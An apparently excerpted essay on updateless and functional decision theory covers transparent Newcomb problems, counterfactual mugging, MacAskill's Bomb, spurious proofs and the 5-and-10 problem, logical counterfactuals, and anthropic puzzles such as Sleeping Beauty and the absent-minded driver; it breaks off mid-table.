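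Making both of Newcomb's boxes transparent gives a harder test, and the right policy depends on what exactly the predictor predicts. Under one rule, it puts the million in the large box if it expects you to take only that box on seeing it full. A stricter rule comes from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*. There the predictor fills the box only if it expects you to take that box alone whether it looks full or empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the small box holds $1,000, the four policies have these average payoffs:

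| If the large box is full | If it is empty | First rule | Drescher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take only the large box | Take both | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $10,010 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Agents who update on what they see follow the policy in the last row. Under the first rule, a UDT agent takes the small box only when the large box is empty. Under Drescher's rule, it takes only the large box, even when it can see that the box is empty. One such agent in a hundred finds the large box empty and gets nothing, though it could have taken $1,000.

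### Paying when you already know the result

A commenter on Nesov's post used a variant of the story to try to explain why someone who has seen tails should still care about the average over heads and tails. Suppose Omega had instead told you that you would have received $10,000, but that it had simulated you and found that you would refuse to pay. You would then wish that you were the sort of person who pays. Both encounters were equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person now. The commenter added that if you want to be someone who does X when Y happens, you have to do X when Y happens.

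This argument depends on inferring that an act is rational because the disposition to do it is good, and a causal theorist rejects that inference here for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. Another commenter objected that the two encounters are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed. Someone who has seen tails can also say that she cares only about what can still happen. Those values are consistent, and a calculation that counts a prize she can't win gives her no reason to change them.

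Other commenters tested the idea with more familiar stakes. In one example, a company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and has only two left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf, and it loses. When Bob asks for his $100, several people thought you owed it to him, one of them because the ticket had been worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But you will still live next door to Bob and may want another favour from him, and Nesov excluded reasons like these. In another commenter's version, Omega asks you to kill fifteen people, and if the coin had landed heads, it would have revealed how to build safe artificial intelligence. One reply was that you should sooner conclude you had gone insane than that Omega had made you this offer.

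A symmetric version of the problem, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, gives a better argument for paying. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead on either outcome, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. The refuser therefore can't dismiss the loss as one that occurs only in a possibility the coin excluded.

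Even here, a causal theorist will say that what you receive on heads depends on what you would have done on tails, and that paying $100 on heads gets you nothing. EDT may not lead you to pay either. You resemble the person you would have been if the coin had landed differently, but that person sees a different result and might respond differently. The case counts against never caring about what you would have done, because that policy loses you money however the coin lands. It doesn't prove that you should pay in the original mugging, where refusing leaves you better off on tails. You could choose to pay only in symmetric cases, though it is hard to see what principle would justify this.

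### No-mega

An agent following UDT pays Omega because of possibilities that did not occur, so adding more possibilities can change whether it pays. A commenter on Nesov's post described a rival called No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega but asks for nothing. No-mega predicts whether you would have paid if you had met Omega instead and it had asked you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

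The commenter then proposed a magic box with a number p written on it. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays the original game. A calculation later in the thread sets the prize at 10 and the payment at 1. An agent who pays Omega expects 4.5 × (1 − p), and an agent who refuses expects 10p. Paying is the better policy only if

4.5 × (1 − p) > 10p

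so p must be below 9/29, or about 0.31. That calculation makes the payment a tenth of the prize. With Nesov's $100 and $10,000, the limit is 99/299, or about 0.33.

The person who did the calculation found the usual explanations of why UDT pays "incomplete and misleading". That seems fair, because they leave out No-mega. But UDT itself can take the number on the box into account. A UDT agent who reads a high number will choose the policy of refusing and do better than an agent committed to paying regardless of the number.

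Some people in the thread replied that once Omega has appeared, No-mega no longer matters. Another commenter objected that a UDT agent's original probabilities still count, so it can't dismiss No-mega just because it has seen Omega. A better reply is that for every No-mega who rewards refusers, one can imagine an opposite who rewards payers, and an agent with no reason to think either more likely can let them cancel. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses a similar symmetry between a being who fills a box with $1,000,000 only for agents who use CDT and another who does so only for agents who use FDT. UDT's advice then depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to beings it has never met, for which it has little evidence.

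### Which probabilities to keep

The figure of $4,950 also depends on calculating from the moment just before the toss, when heads and tails were equally likely. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (July 2009), by LessWrong user MBlume, asks what to do when there is no obvious moment to calculate from. An urn holds one marble, either red or blue. Omega may give you 1,000 units of utility if it is red, and asks you for 1,000 if it is blue. You have studied the urn for years and changed your mind several times about the colour. Omega also shows you years of prices from a prediction market you had never heard of, where people bet on the marble's colour.

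The stakes are equal, so paying is a good policy only if red is more likely than blue. If you gave red a probability of 70% when you were twenty and 40% when you were thirty, those two estimates lead to opposite policies. One commenter suggested using your current beliefs, but you now know that the marble is blue because Omega has looked, so nobody following that rule would ever pay.

UDT uses your original probabilities, but your policy can still depend on evidence. Suppose Omega predicts what you would do with exactly the evidence you have now, including the market prices. If your policy is to pay on this evidence, you gain 1,000 in every history with this evidence and a red marble, and lose 1,000 in every history with this evidence and a blue one. The decision therefore depends on how likely red was, given all your evidence, just before Omega named the colour. If your evidence would have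 been different with a red marble, you can't use this shortcut and have to work out the answer from your original probabilities over whole histories.

Unlike a human, an AI at least has an obvious source for its original probabilities, because its designers write them in. A commenter on Dai's post proposed a rule that makes this explicit. The AI should return whatever its creator would have entered for this input in a giant table, if the creator had had enough time and computing power to fill in the best response to every possible input. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. Even for an AI, the claim that UDT does best means only that it has the highest expected value according to the AI's original probabilities, which may be badly wrong.

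### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill's main objection to FDT, which he presented with a case called Bomb, also applies to UDT. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will slowly burn to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. She has died, but she left a note explaining that she predicted "right" and so planted the bomb. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

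CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for the right box. MacAskill argued that FDT recommends taking the left box, even though it contains a bomb. If your algorithm returned "left", it would almost certainly have returned "left" in the simulation too, and there would be no bomb. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the right box always costs $100, while taking the left box kills you once in 10²⁴ cases. Taking the left box is the better policy unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶.

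This conflicts with what MacAskill called Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that if you know what state the world is in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thought that any plausible decision theory must respect it, and that taking the bomb is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. Critics have turned the old taunt back on followers of FDT, asking, "if you're so rational, why are you dead?"

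One commenter replied that MacAskill did not specify what the simulated version of you sees. Comparing three policies shows that this detail matters a great deal. The table gives the cost of each policy when you can see whether there is a bomb.

| Policy | She predicts your choice on seeing no bomb | She predicts your choice on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the left box | Death, once in 10²⁴ cases | Death, once in 10²⁴ cases |
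| Take the left box unless there is a bomb in it | $100, once in 10²⁴ cases | $100, almost always |
| Always take the right box | $100, always | $100, always |

If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the second policy is best, and UDT gives the answer MacAskill wanted. Taking the bomb is the best policy only if the simulated agent sees it too. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (July 2026) restates the problem so that the prediction is explicitly about what you would do on seeing the bomb, as the objection requires.

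FDT's defenders have continued to discuss Bomb in posts such as *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021). *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) disputes MacAskill's claim that an FDT agent takes the bomb "in the full knowledge" that it will burn. The post compares Bomb to a game in which you wake up in one of two identical rooms, depending on a coin toss. A box in front of you contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking whether you should take it if the coin landed tails would make no sense, because you can't tell which room you are in. Similarly, the post argues, a person who sees the bomb can't tell whether she is real or part of the predictor's simulation. If she is simulated, taking the left box harms nobody and saves the real person $100.

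Commenters pointed out that this defence doesn't cover a predictor that studies your brain and deduces what you will do without running a simulation. FDT still recommends the left box in that case, but you no longer have any reason to suspect that you are simulated. Another commenter agreed that FDT doesn't require this suspicion and that it is a separate issue. So the possibility of being a simulation can't justify FDT's advice in general, although it might persuade a CDT or EDT agent to take the same box.

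Another argument concerned the predictor's note. If your policy is to do the opposite of what the note predicts, she makes a mistake every time she leaves an honest one, which her record means she can almost never do. One commenter considered a predictor who hardly ever leaves notes, but whose notes are nearly always honest. With such a predictor, the best policy is to take the left box unless a note reports a bomb, and then to take the right one. The commenter concluded that MacAskill had analysed a problem without a note and applied the answer to a problem with one. This is the same point as in the table, and it doesn't help if her prediction is about what you do after reading the note.

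Demski's defence doesn't depend on such details. Replying to MacAskill, he argued that a decision problem should include a well-defined process by which agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over that whole process. Agents who take the left box almost never see a bomb, and almost all of them save $100. He compared MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet a mistake. The comparison isn't exact, because the gambler has already lost when he complains, while the person facing the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100.

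In practice, a person in that position should also doubt the story. Suppose she values her life at $10 million and thinks there is more than about one chance in 100,000 that the bomb would be there whatever her policy was. Then taking the right box is the better policy even by UDT's standards, because her expected loss from the bomb is more than $100. MacAskill's case needs an agent who is more certain of the predictor's record than any evidence could justify. This makes the case irrelevant to most real decisions, but a principle such as Guaranteed Payoffs is supposed to hold in imaginary ones too.

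MacAskill's own proposal, global expected utility theory, keeps the causal theorists' distinction between a good disposition and a rational act. The right act, rule, kind of person or anything else one can evaluate is the one that maximises expected utility. If expected utility is read causally and other people can tell what you are like, it can be right to be a person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though defecting is the right act each time. This separation is impossible in updateless theory, where an act is rational when the best policy prescribes it.

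## What it means to suppose that a fixed program had a different output

To choose the best policy, an agent has to work out what would happen under each one, including the policies it will not follow. If the agent is a deterministic program, it has only one possible output for each input, so either "this program takes one box" or "this program takes both boxes" is mathematically false. An agent that follows TDT, UDT or FDT has to suppose that the false statement is true and work out the consequences. Dai left this step to his "mathematical intuition", while Yudkowsky and Soares left it to whoever draws the graph.

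In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. This is the principle of explosion, the subject of Scientific American's *A Married Bachelor Proves That Unicorns Exist*. Suppose a program returns 1, and we also assume that it doesn't. Since it returns 1, the statement "it returns 1 or unicorns exist" is true. But by assumption it doesn't return 1, so unicorns exist. One can prove in the same way both that returning 2 would win a million dollars and that it would win nothing.

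Philosophers call a supposition of this kind a counterpossible, and writers on LessWrong usually call it a logical counterfactual. Stalnaker and Lewis held, roughly, that "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. An impossible A, such as a false sum, holds in no possible world, so on this account every counterpossible is trivially true.

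That is hard to accept, because some counterpossibles seem much more sensible than others. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If P equalled NP (roughly, if any problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), the encryption that protects the internet would fail. That claim would still seem sensible after a proof that P and NP differ. Logicians are still working on the subject, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). A decision theory also needs a procedure for finding the sensible consequences of an agent's own possible outputs, one the agent itself can use.

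### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong, proposed a procedure in 2010. His post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a program called world(), which returns a utility, and a program called agent(), which world() runs somewhere inside itself. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

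"if agent() returns a, then world() returns u"

and then returns the action a that goes with the highest u it has found.

In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both. The code of world() fills the opaque box unless agent() returns 2. The agent can therefore easily prove, without examining its own code, that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and returning 2 yields 1,000, so it returns 1.

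One of those two statements begins with a falsehood, but this does no harm here. Suppose the agent could prove that it does not return 2. It could then prove that returning 2 leads to any payoff at all, including a trillion dollars. The agent would find that theorem, prefer the trillion to the million, and return 2, so its proof system would have proved something false. Therefore, if the proof system is sound and the search is long enough to complete these steps, the agent can't rule out either action, and it finds only one payoff for each.

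A reader wondered why the agent couldn't go through this argument itself, conclude that it will return 1, and so derive a contradiction from returning 2. It can't because the argument assumes that the proof system is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't prove that it won't return 2, so that option remains open to it.

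Slepnev's method also finds copies of the agent without anyone pointing them out. If world() runs a second program that provably returns the same answer as agent(), a proof about the outcome will take that program into account. *Controlling Constant Programs*, which Nesov published about a month later, stresses that the world program does not take the agent's action as an input. The program's output is a single fixed value, and the agent infers how that value depends on its own action.

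One commenter soon pointed out that an agent relying on a module to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, as in Dai's theory, could choose a far worse action even if the module never favoured a false statement. The commenter imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The module gives 99% probability to "action 1 yields 1" and to "action 2 yields 5", so the agent takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1 and, in classical logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false.

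### The choice between $5 and $10

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can happen with proofs in a very simple decision. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the code of the universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

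If such an agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5 instead of the $10 one would expect, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that implication only for statements it can already prove. This is surprising, according to an essay in the review Inference, because whatever a sound system proves is true, so one might expect the system to be able to prove the implication for every P.

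Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent then finds a proof in which the $5 does better, so it takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the two programs.
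6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent passes up the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, but what it proved is true only because it passes up the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thought won't help, since searching further leads the agent to the proof.

Each step of the argument is correct when "if" has its usual meaning in logic, although *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* doubted that the argument was valid. The mistake is to use such an "if" statement to judge what would happen if the agent acted differently.

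Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", since their agent takes the $10 only by default and a proof can only make it switch to the $5. Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the trap if its search is long enough, because it collects all its theorems before acting, including one that taking the $10 yields $10. But the required search length depends on the world and isn't specified in the code of world().

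Slepnev showed in March 2012 that a badly designed search could also mislead an agent of this general kind, a danger first pointed out by Benja Fallenstein, later a MIRI researcher. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The separate program looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that every alternative yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program will find it, the agent will take action 1, and the statement will be true. Löb's theorem then implies that the proof does exist, so the agent verifies it, takes action 1, and gets 5 instead of 10.

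This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the universe does a long calculation before it yields the 10. A genuine proof that the alternative yields 10 has to follow the calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never reaches it. An agent that tries the shortest proofs first may then find the spurious one first.

Assigning probabilities to actions doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can't calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the $10, because that requires dividing zero by zero. If the agent had some doubt about its hardware, it could do the calculation, but the answer might still be unreasonable, as in the cosmic-ray case that Yudkowsky and Soares used against EDT. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can still go through the spurious argument for the case where it does.

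Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to take a $5 bill when they could take a $10 bill instead. People easily choose the $10, even if they have to imagine something absurd, such as having gone blind, to explain why they would take the $5. The example matters because nobody has a general account of how people get this right.

### Repairs and what they cost

The best-known repair comes from Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (December 2011), based on an idea he and Nesov had worked out. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop, so an agent with one can find out whether a proof exists, however long the proof is.

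1. If the proof system proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent immediately takes that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a utility that the system proves would result.
3. It takes the action with the highest utility.

Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe." In the choice between $5 and $10, the system can prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, it could combine the two proofs and conclude that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take the $10, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore contains no spurious proof about either bill, and the agent takes the $10. More generally, if the agent's proof system shows that one action is best, the agent takes it.

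The agent needs a halting oracle, which no real computer has. It also needs a provable utility for every action, and Slepnev wrote that without one it must "break down and cry". He noted that in games where players have different payoffs, some actions often have no provable utility. The repair therefore defines the best choice only for a limited class of problems, though this is still more than earlier versions of UDT did.

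One could instead try to tell good counterfactuals from spurious ones by the length of their proofs, since a short proof might seem more likely to follow how the world really works. Garrabrant informally conjectured something along these lines. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of whole numbers, proves that action 1 yields 10. Otherwise it takes action 2, which yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not.

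Almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would yield 10. Yet the theory proves that action 1 yields 0:

- If the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic must have proved that action 1 yields 10.
- It can also prove that the agent takes action 1, by checking the agent's search.
- It therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and so that it is itself consistent.
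- By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove that.
- So if the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

This proof is short and uses the agent's actual code, but its conclusion is not what we mean by "what would happen". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

Another repair is epsilon-exploration, in which an agent takes each action at random with some small probability, so it eventually learns from experience what the $10 yields. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats this as the probabilistic counterpart of playing chicken. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among simulated traders. Without exploration, a trader can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the agent therefore avoids the action, the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next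 round.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them. A larger problem is that a random act may have different results from the same act done deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft may pay well, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or may excuse it as an anomaly. But an applicant who steals routinely won't get the job. The agent therefore learns the wrong lesson from exploration in Newcomb-like problems, which these theories were meant to solve.

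Randomness also causes problems when an agent has copies. A commenter on the halting-oracle post suggested giving every agent a small chance of being replaced by one that acts at random, only as an aid to calculation. Slepnev objected that this works only if the copies make the same random choices, which isn't realistic for players in a prisoner's dilemma.

A simpler repair is to withhold the agent's source code from the part that does the proving. That part then can't prove what the agent will do, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observed that this restores the barrier between agent and world that the theory was meant to avoid. This repair would work for choosing between two bills. But an agent that can't use its own code can't prove that a program elsewhere will return the same answer, so it loses its advantage against predictors and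 twins.

### Graphs against proofs

Soares and Fallenstein compare the proof-based approach with the graph-based one used by TDT and FDT, in which the agent intervenes on the node for its algorithm. The intervention cuts that node off from the code that determines it, so no contradiction arises. This approach also handles the $5 and $10 bills without difficulty, but the graph it requires is hard to draw.

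To draw the graph, the agent has to recognise its own algorithm in a world made of transistors and molecules. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask whether it would still succeed if the other player's program were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. The problem is harder when the other player isn't a perfect copy. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. With the right graph, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. But someone has to work out that the opponent's action depends on both the agent's algorithm and a separate source of randomness. Nobody knows how to do this in general for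 an opponent who relies on a rough model of the agent.

A decision theory based on proofs doesn't need a graph. Soares and Fallenstein's version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for an action that provably leads to it. Against an exact twin, it first tries a payoff of 3 and finds no action that provably yields it. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. The proof has to establish that the two programs give the same answer, so nobody needs to mark the twin in advance.

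This version works when the algorithm evaluates its own options, for much the same reason as Slepnev's 2010 agent does. It fails when it evaluates another program's. Take a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. The algorithm can prove that the program doesn't output Medium, so by explosion it can also prove that Medium would yield 3. If it considers Medium before High, it reports that Medium is the program's best option. A method for identifying good decisions shouldn't give an answer that depends on the order in which it considers them, even though one may doubt that such a program has options at all. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

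The proof-based version also requires a halting oracle, and it can't handle chance because it looks for an action that is certain to lead to a given outcome. Using expected utility instead would mean conditioning on outputs with probability zero. Neither approach is complete. The graph-based approach specifies how to suppose a different output, but not what depends on that output. An agent can discover these dependencies through proofs, but it can't always tell the real ones from the spurious ones.

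### Which systems run the same computation

In "What Program Are You?", a 2009 LessWrong post, Robin Hanson said he thought that talk of "the" computation an agent runs was confused, because one can divide any physical object into a program and its data in countless ways. At one extreme, everything in the universe runs the same program, the laws of physics, and objects differ only in their data. At the other, each physical state is its own program, with no data. If you choose as though you control the output of your computation, you therefore seem to control everything under the first description and only yourself under the second.

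Yudkowsky replied that the computation in TDT is the expected utility formula the agent is evaluating, not its whole brain. He added that a pocket calculator can also be described in many ways. If someone enters 3 + 3 and the screen shows 6, this can be a fact about a sum, about a circuit, or about whether 3 + 3 is even. These descriptions should lead to compatible conclusions about other calculators, and if they conflict, the reasoning has gone wrong. This answers Hanson for an agent that computes the formula exactly, but Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know what to say about an agent that only approximates it, as every real agent would.

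MacAskill made a related objection in his 2019 critique of FDT. He imagined a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the minus sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer and so runs a different algorithm. If the sign has the opposite meaning there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill held that the physical processes don't determine which interpretation is right. If so, whether Newcomb's predictor has run your algorithm may also depend on how someone interprets its symbols.

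The objection counts against a theory based only on whether two systems run the same algorithm. It is weaker against one based on what follows from the agent's output, because anyone who knows how the foreign calculator works can infer its display from ours, whatever the minus sign means. Dai had already allowed for programs that return only the first bit of the agent's answer, and a proof-based agent can reason about a program that always does the opposite of what the agent does. But "what follows" then has to mean what genuinely depends on the output, so the objection leads back to the problem of spurious counterfactuals, which a definition of sameness would not have solved.

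### Learning what depends on what

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give FDT a cleaner definition. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Write D for the decision, R for the rule, O for what the agent observes and U for utility. The expected utilities that the three theories maximise are then

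- EDT: E(U | D = d, O = o)
- CDT: E(U | do(D = d), O = o)
- FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

An FDT agent differs from a CDT agent in being updateless and in how it interprets the intervention. Suppose that you and your twin run programs compiled from the same source code. Changing your rule could mean changing only the result of compiling your copy, which leaves the twin as it was, or changing how the source code compiles everywhere, which changes the twin too. MacDermott and colleagues call the first reading physical and the second logical.

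Separating the two differences gives further theories, including updateless CDT and updateful FDT. Other writers had often discussed updateless CDT, under names such as policy-CDT, but MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier account of updateful FDT. Agents that follow updateful FDT use the logical reading but condition on what they have observed.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
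|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the prediction depends physically on the agent's rule, which is in place before the predictor acts. Only the twin case requires logical dependence. Anyone who wants an agent to take one box can therefore avoid most of the difficulties of reasoning from false mathematics, if they let the agent choose its rule as if the prediction had not yet been made. A causal theorist would object to this for the same reasons they would object to any updateless theory.

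A CDT agent could in principle learn its causal graph from randomised trials, by assigning acts to similar agents and recording the results. An EDT agent only needs to observe what happens to agents like itself. But MacDermott and colleagues can't say, even in principle, what observation or experiment would let an FDT agent learn how the world would differ if its source code compiled differently everywhere. They call this FDT's epistemic problem and think solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

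They suggest updateless EDT as a probably adequate substitute, since it only requires knowing which outcomes go with which rules. It seems to disagree with FDT only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which many philosophers regard as poorly defined. This option is attractive for someone who studies AI systems from outside and can observe many of them. It is less helpful to an agent that already knows its own rule, because the agent gives every other rule a probability of zero, and conditioning on one of them again means dividing zero by zero.

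Formal work since then has made some progress on what agents can do with known dependencies. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the problems idealised agents face when they are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals with several such agents at once. Game theorists normally assume that when one player considers changing its policy, the others' policies stay the same. The paper replaces this assumption with an explicit statement of how the players' policies are related, and defines an "embedded equilibrium" as a situation where no player would gain by changing its policy once those relations are taken into account. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. But the definition requires a commonly agreed method for evaluating the changes, so the players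 still need another way to find out how their policies are related.

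## Deciding when you may be one of several copies or a simulation

An agent may know exactly which systems will make the same choice as it does and still not know which of them it is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. People rarely face it in any serious form, because nobody can copy a person or cleanly remove an hour of someone's memory, but both are easy to do with a program. An operator can start twenty instances from one file, restore an old backup, or run the program in a test environment that looks just like the real one. Anyone who designs a program to make its own decisions must therefore consider how it should choose when several instances of it receive the same inputs.

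Wei Dai came to decision theory through this question. His 2012 post *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* starts with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about memory loss, and "indexical uncertainty in general". It then lists questions such as how to choose if every possible world exists, and ends with Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. In the comments, Dai said the earliest piece he linked to dated from 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would handle probabilities once they could copy minds. Before he arrived at UDT, he considered the idea that a decision only selects the branch of the quantum universe in which one's consciousness continues.

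One commenter thought philosophers had invented the difficulty. An engineer whose controller drives two robot arms wired in parallel uses one variable for both, and can do the same for two identical controllers with one arm each. UDT handles copies in much the same way. But the engineer knows how many arms there are, whereas in the harder puzzles the number of copies depends on chance or on what the copies choose.

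### Sleeping Beauty

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

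Halfers say the probability of heads is 1/2, because Sleeping Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new by waking. Thirders say it is 1/3, because waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails and on Tuesday after tails all feel the same to her, and each had the same chance of happening.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) traces the dispute to three intuitions that can't all be right: that heads should have probability 1/2 when Beauty wakes, that it should have probability 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, and that she should update on that news in the usual way. A halfer who updates on learning that it is Monday has to raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, while a thirder raises it from 1/3 to 1/2. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because half of all runs have heads but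 only a third of all awakenings follow heads, and the two sides disagree about which of these frequencies Beauty's probability should match.

### The absent-minded driver

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a related problem in which the agent also has to act. Dai presented it to LessWrong in *the absent minded driver* (2009). A driver comes to junction X and, if he continues, to junction Y. The payoff is 0 for leaving at X, 4 for leaving at Y, and 1 for driving past both. The junctions look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

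Let p be the probability that he continues at a junction. Before he sets out, the trip is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would be worth 1 and always leaving would be worth nothing.

Now he reaches a junction. Let α be the probability that it is X. If he continues two times in three, he reaches Y two-thirds as often as X, so a thirder would set α to 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. He then calculates the value of each p again:

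α[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)]

With α at 3/5, the best choice is p = 1/3. He always knew he would come to a junction, so he seems to have learned nothing, yet he now wants to abandon his plan. If he uses p = 1/3 at every junction, his expected payoff is only 1.

Part of the mistake is that he changes p at both junctions but keeps an α that was right only for the old p. A commenter corrected this by replacing α with 1/(1 + p), and the best choice became about 0.53, which is still not 2/3. The corrected formula gives extra weight to trips that pass through both junctions, although each trip has only one payoff.

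Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied to Piccione and Rubinstein that there is no inconsistency. At a junction, the driver controls only what he does there, so he should hold his choice at the other junction fixed. Suppose he expects to continue there with probability 2/3. If he is at X, leaving pays 0 and continuing pays 2 on average. If he is at Y, leaving pays 4 and continuing pays 1. Continuing therefore gains 2 with probability 3/5 and loses 3 with probability 2/5:

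3/5 × 2 − 2/5 × 3 = 0

Both actions are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

Dai wondered why the driver shouldn't carry out the plan he made at the start, as a UDT agent does. The method of Aumann and colleagues can allow several policies when only one of them is the best plan. If the driver can't randomise, it allows none. A driver who expects to always continue thinks he is equally likely to be at X or Y, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. A driver who expects to always leave must be at X, and should continue so that he can leave at Y and collect 4. The method therefore rules out both policies, even though always continuing is better. But a commenter on Dai's post objected that UDT gets the right answer without using the probability of being at X, so it is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

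Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argued that the paradox arises only for thirders. At a junction, a halfer gives each complete trip the same probability as he did at the start, so the best p is still 2/3. But this works only if he imagines changing his choice at both junctions together. The table shows the value of p for each combination of views.

| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
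| Changes both junctions together | 0.53 | 0.67 |
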